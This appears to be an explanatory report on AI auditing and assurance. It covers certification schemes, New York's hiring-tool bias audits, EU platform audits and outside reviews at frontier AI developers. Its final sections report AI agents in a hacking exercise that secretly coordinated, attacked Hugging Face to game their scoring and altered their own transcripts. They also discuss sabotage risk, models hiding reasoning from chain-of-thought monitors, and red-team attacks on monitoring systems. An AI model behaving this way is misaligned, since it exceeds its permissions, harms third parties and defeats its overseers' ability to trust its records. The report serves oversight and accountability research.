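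Schellman describes itself as the first ANAB-accredited certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. Accounting firms have since entered this market. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports Aprio's accreditation in July 2026. The same firm may sell a client both an accountant's opinion and a certificate, so the two professions differ partly in method.

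Accreditation is usually voluntary. A firm without it can still sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so buyers have to look for the accreditation body's mark or search its register to check that a certifier is accredited. The accreditation body's assessors watch only a few of a certifier's audits and do not repeat them. They can find out whether the certifier's staff generally know how to examine an impact assessment, but not whether those staff missed something at the CV-screening company.

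### Why a certificate does not show that a model is safe

A company can satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 by setting its own objectives, measuring progress and responding when it falls short. The standard sets no maximum error rate, minimum impact ratio or list of capabilities that a model must not have. The certifier checks that the company follows this process, and doesn't have to run the model. The general rules for certifiers forbid a company to put the certification mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product itself has passed.

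The CV-screening company could therefore deserve its certificate even though its system marks down warehouse applicants over fifty. An alert certifier might usefully ask why the impact assessment left out age. But if the company had followed a reasonable procedure and missed the problem, the certifier would have little reason to refuse the certificate.

The certificate also does not show that a product complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act regulates each high-risk system and requires the provider to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation and gives it more freedom to decide which risks to accept. The CV-screening company could hold the certificate without the technical documentation, automatic logs or declaration of conformity that the Act requires.

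ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not give a company the presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act that comes with EN 18286, the harmonised standard for quality management. It still saves work, since many of the same procedures and records serve both standards. KPMG's announcement describes AIUC-1 as putting the AI Act and other frameworks into practice, but an AIUC-1 certificate can't replace the Act's conformity assessment.

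The table shows what a buyer of the CV-screening system could conclude from a clean result under each scheme.

| Result | What the buyer learns | A fault the examiner could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion under IDW PS 861 on a period | The company's measures for its AI system were suitable and worked | A performance target that is too easy |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The company's controls over security and any other chosen category worked | Unfair rankings |
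| AIUC-1 certificate | The agent that the company submitted met the standard, including its technical tests | Faults in a model that the company did not submit |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has working procedures for managing AI risks | A harm that those procedures overlooked |

### Internal and public-sector auditors

Internal auditors and government auditors use their own guidance. The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, published an AI auditing framework in 2017 and updated it in 2024. The framework separates the duties of the board, the managers who run and control AI, and the internal auditors who check them. A useful early step for an internal auditor is to find out which AI systems the organisation uses, a question that an external auditor with a narrow contract may never ask.

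*Auditing machine learning algorithms*, first published in 2020, is a joint guide by the national bodies that audit government spending (supreme audit institutions) in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. It covers a model from project planning through data and development to use and evaluation, and includes a catalogue of questions and risks. Under the guide, some auditors should understand machine learning well enough to inspect code or rebuild part of a model. Supreme audit institutions often have a legal right to government records that a private auditor would have to negotiate for. In 2022, the Dutch institution examined nine algorithms used by the government and found that only three met all its basic requirements.

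### Who should be allowed to audit AI?

The White House Accord commits six large developers to hire external auditors or evaluators but does not define who qualifies. Established audit firms want it to include a definition. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, argues that assurance firms have spent decades developing rules on competence, independence and quality review. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and have outsiders review their work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, adds that proper rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

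Both firms sell such audits, and strict entry rules could shut out their competitors, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. An auditor who spends six weeks testing records will lose business to one who spends three days, unless buyers can tell the reports apart. Desai also warns against a process that small developers can't afford.

Accountants make a similar case for themselves. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a joint report by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart that presents AI assurance as an opportunity for the profession. *The trust problem with AI*, from CPABC, the accountants' body in British Columbia, cites accountants' experience with controls, risk and established criteria, but calls the idea that they will do this work alone naïve.

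Technical evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, can judge whether an AI test was well designed, which most accountants cannot. Suppose a developer claims that its model failed a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. An accountant can confirm that staff tested the right version, that nobody altered the results and that a manager reviewed them. But the accountant probably can't tell whether the model's instructions were so poor that even a capable model would have failed. An evaluator who has tested many models could spot that quickly and try better instructions.

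Evaluators who are good at drawing out a model's abilities may miss other problems, such as models missing from the developer's list or an approval written after the release. Most evaluators also have no professional body that inspects their work or can expel them. Desai accepts that neither background automatically qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system.

The obvious solution is a mixed team, which is why Brundage and colleagues propose consortia and subcontracting. Under ISAE 3000, however, the assurance practitioner must still sign the conclusion and remains responsible even for findings that rest on an expert's work. This suits an audit of the CV-screening company's release records, but it suits a search for dangerous capabilities less well, because the practitioner would be taking responsibility for the part of the work they understand least. For such a search, it would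 make more sense for an evaluator to lead and an accountant to check the records.

Training could narrow the gap between auditors and AI engineers, but so far most of it is for auditors. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers a credential in AI auditing that covers governance, operations and audit techniques. According to Data Centre Solutions' *ISACA launches 'groundbreaking' advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification*, applicants must already hold an established qualification in IT auditing, internal auditing or accountancy, so an engineer experienced in testing language models would have to earn one of those first.

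### An auditor of auditors

A qualification shows what auditors know when they pass an exam, but buyers also need someone to check the quality of the auditors' later work. SOC 2 reports show how that quality can come into doubt. Software companies now help clients collect evidence and prepare for the examination. According to Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, this has made some of the work more efficient but has also led to promises of "fast and easy" reports, which have damaged confidence in SOC 2 reports. Accountants who rely on such a company for clients may be reluctant to challenge the company or those clients. The main check on this work is peer review, in which accountants examine one another's firms, and Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has given reviewers new guidance on the risks in SOC 2 engagements.

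Brundage and colleagues propose stronger oversight for frontier AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI equivalent would be a nonprofit that sets standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw accreditation from poor auditors. The AI evaluation community would also set up an accreditation programme with several grades and specialities, so an organisation could qualify to test for cyberattack risks, for example, without claiming expertise in biology.

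The paper's other proposals deal with independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people who moved between a developer and an audit firm would have to wait before working on related audits. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper's contributors include staff of AIUC, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, all of which could gain from a larger audit market. Listed contributors do not necessarily agree with every proposal.

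The PCAOB's record gives some support to the idea. Its inspectors have repeatedly found audits based on too little evidence, which investors could not have discovered from the audit reports. Journal of Accountancy reports that such cases fell significantly between the 2024 and 2025 inspections. One year's decline doesn't prove that inspections improved the audits, but nobody would have known about the decline without them.

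An AI version of the PCAOB would be harder to run. PCAOB inspectors compare an audit with detailed standards, while auditors of frontier models have few standards to follow. The inspectors would also need the same rare skills as the auditors, and many would have to come from audit firms or AI developers. Brundage and colleagues want the body to adapt as fast as the private sector, but a requirement for government approval would slow it down. It could avoid some of this delay by seeking approval for stable rules, such as those on independence and record-keeping, and issuing technical methods as guidance, which it can change quickly.

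Such a body would probably need legislation, and the Accord's signatories are due to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. As a smaller step that could start without a new law, Brundage and colleagues also suggest that companies, insurers and philanthropists pay independent researchers to assess the quality of AI audits and publish the results. The researchers could not withdraw accreditation, but they could check whether each report in a sample states its criteria, the access the auditor had and the tests that failed.

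## What have legally required AI audits found, and how reliable are they?

New York City employers have had to publish bias audits of their automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the first audits of large online platforms under EU law appeared in 2024. So far, these audits have provided little reliable information about how the AI systems behave. Few New York employers have published one, the city has rarely checked the published audits, and many of the audits omit information readers need. Clearer results have come from a public auditor in the Netherlands, which chose what to examine and had a legal right to the evidence.

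### Most New York employers published nothing

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 randomly sampled employers, about as long as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices telling candidates about an automated hiring tool from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

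The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether that is the case, so it doesn't follow that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Suppose two employers buy the CV-screening system. One rejects everyone who scores below 60, and the other treats the score as one of several equally important factors. Only the first needs an audit, and an applicant can't tell which employer is which.

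Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is outside its scope. They list seven possible explanations. Some are innocent, such as an employer that has no automated tool or that sends its notices by email. Others would be breaches, such as an employer that has never heard of the law or has an audit and keeps it private. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

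The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. But a longer search had a similar result. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

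This problem comes from the way the city wrote the law, so better auditors would not solve it. Wright and colleagues suggest that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. They also want employers to send their audits to one public collection. Each employer now posts its own, and the students clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer looking for a report.

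### Why an employer might hide a bad result

The audits in the Cornell study contained 386 impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. Only nine were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. Either the tools were mostly fair by this measure, or employers with worse results did not publish them.

Some evidence supports the less flattering explanation. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in New York's audits. Some said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.80 for two groups, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

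An employer with a low ratio has a financial reason not to publish it. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, for failing to publish, but publishing could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit that might cost far more. A lawyer could reasonably advise that not publishing was the smaller risk, especially if the city rarely issued fines. The federal government's recent retreat from the four-fifths rule may weaken this incentive, but applicants can still sue.

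Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers held back bad audits, and their data would look much the same if good tools were common. The published ratios are therefore not a reliable basis for estimating how fair hiring tools in New York are.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller's office audited how DCWP, the city department responsible, enforced Local Law 144 in the two years from July 2023. In December 2025, the office called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

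DCWP relied mainly on complaints from the public, so the Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's information line with complaints about hiring tools. 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP had received very few complaints and argued that there was no evidence of widespread violations. This argument is weak because most complaints did not reach DCWP and applicants have no way to know whether the law covers a tool.

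The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, where DCWP had found one. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DCWP staff had not followed the agency's own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped them with the statistics.

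The comparison shows that DCWP's review was superficial, but it does not give a violation rate. The 17 findings are potential breaches that nobody has fully investigated. The 32 companies also came from Cornell researchers' and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of companies with published audits, so the review covered employers that had at least tried to comply and left out those that published nothing.

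Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's office concluded that DCWP had this power but seldom used it. DCWP agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track when yearly audits are due, and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to study why complaints were rare, create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or investigate all the potential breaches.

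Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Their main figures match DLA Piper's.

DCWP has become more aggressive in 2026, though not specifically about hiring tools. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), Commissioner Sam Levine has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Levine's priorities include pricing, subscriptions and decisions made by algorithms, and WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine wants to enforce existing laws against AI companies. The bias audit rule is still the one that took effect in July 2023, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) shows. More inspectors could find more bad audits under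 that rule, but employers would still decide for themselves whether they need an audit.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80, which looks worse than the results in the Cornell study. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, one for each sex, ethnic group and combination of the two, and a single low ratio puts the audit in the 53%. None of the low ratios came from a simple comparison of men with women, and some will be due to chance, particularly for small groups.

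Auditors disagreed even about how to calculate impact ratios. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If an auditor decides that a group is too small to be the comparison but still reports its ratio, that ratio will exceed 1 whenever the group's selection rate is higher than the comparison group's.

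Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their sex or ethnicity, and the published ratios exclude them. In several audits, these applicants greatly outnumbered the rest.

Applicants who do not state their sex can make a large difference to the ratio. Suppose the CV-screening system shortlists 120 of 400 men (30%) and 108 of 400 women (27%) at one employer, so the women's ratio is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women, the ratio would be 0.72 if the system rejected them all (108 / 500, or 21.6%) and 1.39 if it shortlisted them all (208 / 500, or 41.6%). Both cases are far-fetched, but even if only half of the 100 were women, the ratio could be as low as 0.80 if the system rejected all 50 and the men's rate stayed at 30%.

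Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the extreme case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share was 28%. The published ratios are therefore often not enough to determine whether a tool meets the threshold, though these figures don't show that the tools were biased.

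Three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants. But the law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. Some employers appeared to have published the same results. For example, Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies had posted on hiring tools from HireVue. An employer with a much higher cut-off score than the others could post such a report without learning anything about its own hiring.

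Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the rule allows when there is too little real data. At least one audit took applicants' scores from a random number generator. With enough applicants, random scores put about half of every group above the median. Every impact ratio is then close to 1, so the tool looks fair to a reader who sees only the ratios, whatever the tool does.

In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues also could not find which job the employer used the tool for. In 86%, they could not find when the employer started using it, a date the law requires. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit each year for any tool still in use. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones.

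Companies nevertheless described the results confidently. One seller wrote that its audit ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which data on most applicants' sex or ethnicity was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Separating the causes of failure

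New York's poor results have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Source of the failure | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The law | Employers decide whether they need an audit | Define the scope by what the tool does |
| Enforcement | DCWP found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones | Inspections that don't depend on complaints |
| Criteria | For tools that score applicants, the audit ignores the employer's cut-off | Calculate selection rates at the cut-off in use |
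| Auditing | An auditor used random numbers as applicants' scores | Someone who repeats part of the auditor's work |

Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that neither the city's first measure for scoring tools, which compared average scores, nor the scoring rate that replaced it can reliably detect bias, because both ignore much of the distribution of scores. The researchers worked for Holistic AI, which later carried out about a fifth of the published audits. An auditor may therefore have to report a measure it knows is weak.

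*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules do not specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring decision. The rules also leave the auditor to decide what access and evidence are enough. An auditor who examines only the tool is therefore following the rules. If a recruiter then ignores every applicant the tool ranks below tenth, the audit will miss the effect, and it would be unfair to blame the auditor alone.

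### Audits of large online platforms

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act cover far more than New York's, including how a platform handles complaints, advertising and risks to children. The first reports on services such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok came out in late 2024. The platforms chose their own auditors, and most hired large accounting firms. EY audited Meta's and Google's services. X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI.

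The conclusions on each duty in these reports are much more useful than the overall opinion, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that filed one report late would receive the same overall opinion as one that ignores illegal content. If an auditor examines 50 duties and the platform has a 5% chance of failing each one independently, the chance of a negative overall opinion is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

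In the first round of audits, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. This is understandable, since the Commission can demand evidence that an auditor has not seen and might reach the opposite conclusion a few months later. But the Commission tends to investigate the duties that worry it most, so the public is left without an independent opinion where it most needs one.

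Recommender systems, which decide what a user sees next, illustrate how much the criteria matter. Article 38 of the Act requires a large platform to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. An auditor can test this by creating two accounts, watching only football on one and only cookery on the other, and then turning off personalisation on both. If the two accounts then get very different feeds at the same time and place, the auditor has a reason to doubt that the setting works. If the feeds match, the auditor should still inspect the code or logs, because the system might use personal data that the two accounts share. The auditor can then reach a firm conclusion on whether the platform complies.

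The duty to reduce serious risks, such as those to users' mental health, has no such test. An auditor can confirm that a platform introduced a reminder to take a break after an hour of videos, but not that the reminder reduces the risk enough. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) criticizes American and European law more broadly for often leaving unclear what it means to "audit" an AI system.

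The Commission has not relied on the audits to enforce the Act. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million over the misleading design of its blue checkmarks, faults in its public record of advertisements, and its refusal to give researchers access to public data. The Commission opened the investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. The fine therefore shows that a regulator can enforce these duties using its own powers, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the audits.

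### A public auditor with legal access

The Netherlands Court of Audit, by contrast, examines government bodies, which cannot choose or dismiss it, and has a legal right to their records. Its 2022 audit covered nine government algorithms, ranging from simple decision rules to more complex systems. The police used one to predict where crimes would happen, and another helped to process housing benefit.

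The auditors' criteria, published the year before, covered who was responsible for the algorithm, the quality of the model and its data, privacy, and the security of the computers it ran on. Ethical questions, such as whether the algorithm treated people fairly, were part of each area. Six of the nine algorithms did not meet the basic requirements. The problems included weak control over how well the algorithm worked, a lack of checks for bias, and the risk of unauthorised access.

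The auditors chose only nine algorithms, and not at random, so the result does not show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are faulty. It is still more informative than a typical New York audit, because the auditors applied the same criteria to every system, had access to what they needed, and published failures as well as passes, so government bodies could not withhold bad results.

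In 2024, the auditors asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out, and counted 433. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. The auditors' earlier, close examination of nine algorithms could not have revealed these gaps. The count relied on what each organisation reported, so there may have been more systems.

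Even an auditor with strong legal powers usually cannot force anyone to act on its findings. In 2023, the New York State Comptroller made recommendations on how New York City's government should use AI. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that the city had only partly carried them out three years later.

### When the auditee chooses and pays

New York employers and large platforms both hire their own auditors. An auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to avoid upsetting the client, and a client who expects a bad result can look for a more lenient firm. Even without a bribe, the auditor might accept a weak explanation or test the version of the system that the client suggests.

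It is hard to tell from published audits whether the way auditors are paid affects their honesty. The New York auditor that never published a failure may have had only clients whose systems passed, or clients whose systems failed may have kept the results private. To find out, researchers need to change how auditors are paid and compare their reports with the truth.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and published the results in 2013. Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure what came out of their chimneys and drains. The researchers and the state's pollution regulator took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system. The other half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system, which ran for two years, had four main features:

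- The regulator assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were close to the engineers' figures.

Under the old system, many auditors reported false figures. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (tiny particles of soot and dust), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to cluster just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that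 the incentives made the difference rather than the firms' character.

Pollution from these factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system, and most of the drop came from the worst polluters. A standard deviation measures how much pollution normally varies between factories, so this was a modest but real improvement. Owners presumably cut emissions because they could no longer count on a false report and feared that the regulator would act on what the auditors found.

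### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to who pays them and whether anyone checks their work. The regulator introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have done little without the back-checks, or the back-checks alone might have been enough.

Local Law 144 resembles the Gujarat system in that a second person can check the auditor's result, by recalculating an impact ratio in one case and taking another reading at a chimney in the other. New York could charge employers a fee, assign auditors at random from a list of qualified firms, and have someone else repeat one audit in five. The repeat auditor would immediately notice scores that came from a random number generator, and would probably catch a ratio above 1.

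But the engineers in Gujarat took their own samples from the chimney. If the CV-screening company's customer deletes 200 rejected women from a spreadsheet and gives the same file to both auditors, both will calculate the same wrong ratio. A useful back-check would need to get the data directly from the system that scored the applicants. Honest auditors also wouldn't help with employers that decide the law doesn't apply to them.

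Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding them. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it does not require an employer that accurately reports a ratio of 0.60 to change anything. Better auditors would give applicants and regulators more reliable numbers, but employers might respond much less than the factories did.

The comparison is weakest for audits that depend on judgement. Two skilled, honest evaluators might test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack and get different results because only one finds the right instructions. If a regulator paid evaluators according to how closely they agreed, they might all adopt the same standard test and stop looking for unusual faults. For such work, a better back-check would be to check whether the evaluator tried hard enough and reported everything, or to give the evaluator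 a model with a known hidden fault.

### The case for letting companies pay

Companies have long paid their own financial auditors, and there are reasonable arguments for doing the same with AI audits. The company benefits from the audit, so it seems fair for it to pay. It may also share more with a firm it has chosen and trusts with confidential information. An auditor who returns each year learns how the company works, while a randomly assigned newcomer might spend weeks finding out which of its systems matter. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors, which AI does not yet have.

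A public fund has its own risks. A government that controls the fees could cut them so far that auditors could afford to do only quick audits, or it could favour auditors who suited its politics. If the regulator picks the auditor, it may be reluctant to admit that the auditor did poor work.

Those who favour payment by the company therefore usually propose safeguards. The Digital Services Act has several, including a ban on fees that depend on the audit's result. These safeguards remove some obvious conflicts but leave the main one, because a platform can keep an auditor for ten years, and an auditor the platform finds too strict in the first year could lose nine more years of fees. The Act also allows a firm to audit both a platform and its parent company's accounts. EY does this for Meta and Google, so it could lose other large fees if it upsets either client.

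Brundage and colleagues consider it urgent to explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. As a compromise, the company could pay a fixed fee and choose one of three qualified firms that a regulator had selected at random. The company could still avoid a firm it distrusted, but it could not search the whole market for the most lenient one.

Back-checks would be easier to introduce because they don't change who pays the auditor. DCWP could pick ten published audits a year, obtain the applicant data and have its new research division recalculate the ratios. The Gujarat trial does not prove that this would be enough, but an auditor who invented the scores might at least be caught.

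## What have outside reviewers been able to verify at frontier AI developers?

No law requires frontier AI developers to hire a safety auditor, so outsiders have examined developers' internal evidence only by invitation, on terms they negotiated with the company. Most of the published examples come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff have found errors in what developers believed about their own systems, but they have also had to accept much without verifying it.

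### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here meant harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as secretly corrupting its successor's training data. Anthropic asked METR to judge the argument and to comment on what the public version left out.

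METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. The reviewers read the full report, a critique by Anthropic's own staff and sample data from earlier tests. They sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous capability. To check the answers, they asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

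The most useful finding came from a follow-up question about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions, but a model may learn to hide such signs if its training penalises them. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. The first answer, which was much like a written representation, was unreliable even though nobody seems to have intended to mislead.

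METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low, but thought the company was too confident on some points, because Opus 4 might pursue bad aims or recognise a test without writing anything down. An early draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor problems, of which three significant and nine minor ones remained after revisions. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although the estimate mattered to its view of what Opus 4 could do.

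Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic had the right to read the review before publication, and it changed nothing. METR also compared the full report with the public version, which readers with only the public version could not do, and confirmed that the cuts were small, clearly marked and justified on balance.

METR reviewed two more Anthropic reports in the first half of 2026, again using non-public material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. In the other report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The risk may still be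 low, but METR was at least willing to disagree publicly with a company it depends on for access. METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of that review, with an appendix on the differences. In October and November it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next report.

METR sometimes tests a company's controls directly. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI also found new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who only read the companies' descriptions of their monitoring would probably have missed these vulnerabilities.

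Developers now have slightly less control over what outside reviewers publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot with several developers, and they had no right to approve the industry-wide report, though some companies had that right in earlier work. METR nevertheless says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

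In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake, and the agents seem to have attacked the site mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could cheat.

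For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, which made six. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
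3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the design of the exercises contribute?

The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and a log of more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, an internal prototype that OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report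 except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

The investigators' check for missing records is a good example of audit work. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI added a set of about 1,200, chosen by a simpler rule meant to include every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is the same method as comparing a list of releases with a folder of bias tests. The check could not reveal messages missing from the log itself, which OpenAI also supplied.

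The agents had also tampered with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found that an agent had run a different command from the one shown. These were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out that it had missed others.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the agents made errors that it did not catch for some time, and expects that others remain. Sol was also one of the models that took part in the incident. An auditor would normally avoid using the auditee's product to examine evidence about that product, though here it may have been the only practical way to read so much confidential material in six days.

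The investigation gave the public a detailed outside account of what the agents did and why, but OpenAI's conduct was out of scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week late because its monitoring was inadequate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Both accounts rest on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which METR did not see before publication. OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI and advisers it chose for answers to the questions a regulator would probably ask first.

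Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach did not trigger a report under California's SB 53, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

### What outsiders have not yet published

As of early December 2026, none of the companies appears to have named the auditor it promised to hire under the White House Accord.

There also seems to be no published audit of whether a frontier developer has followed its own safety framework. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that several groups grade these frameworks, but mostly from public information. One reason for the lack of audits is that the frameworks often describe safeguards vaguely and set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk, which leaves an auditor little to verify. METR's reviews come closest, but in them METR assesses whether an argument about risk is convincing. The only information on compliance in the 2025 review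 is Anthropic's statement that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its framework.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which give readers a way to compare a ten-week review with a six-day investigation. The levels grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could have very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

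| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | At least months | Several years | Continuous |
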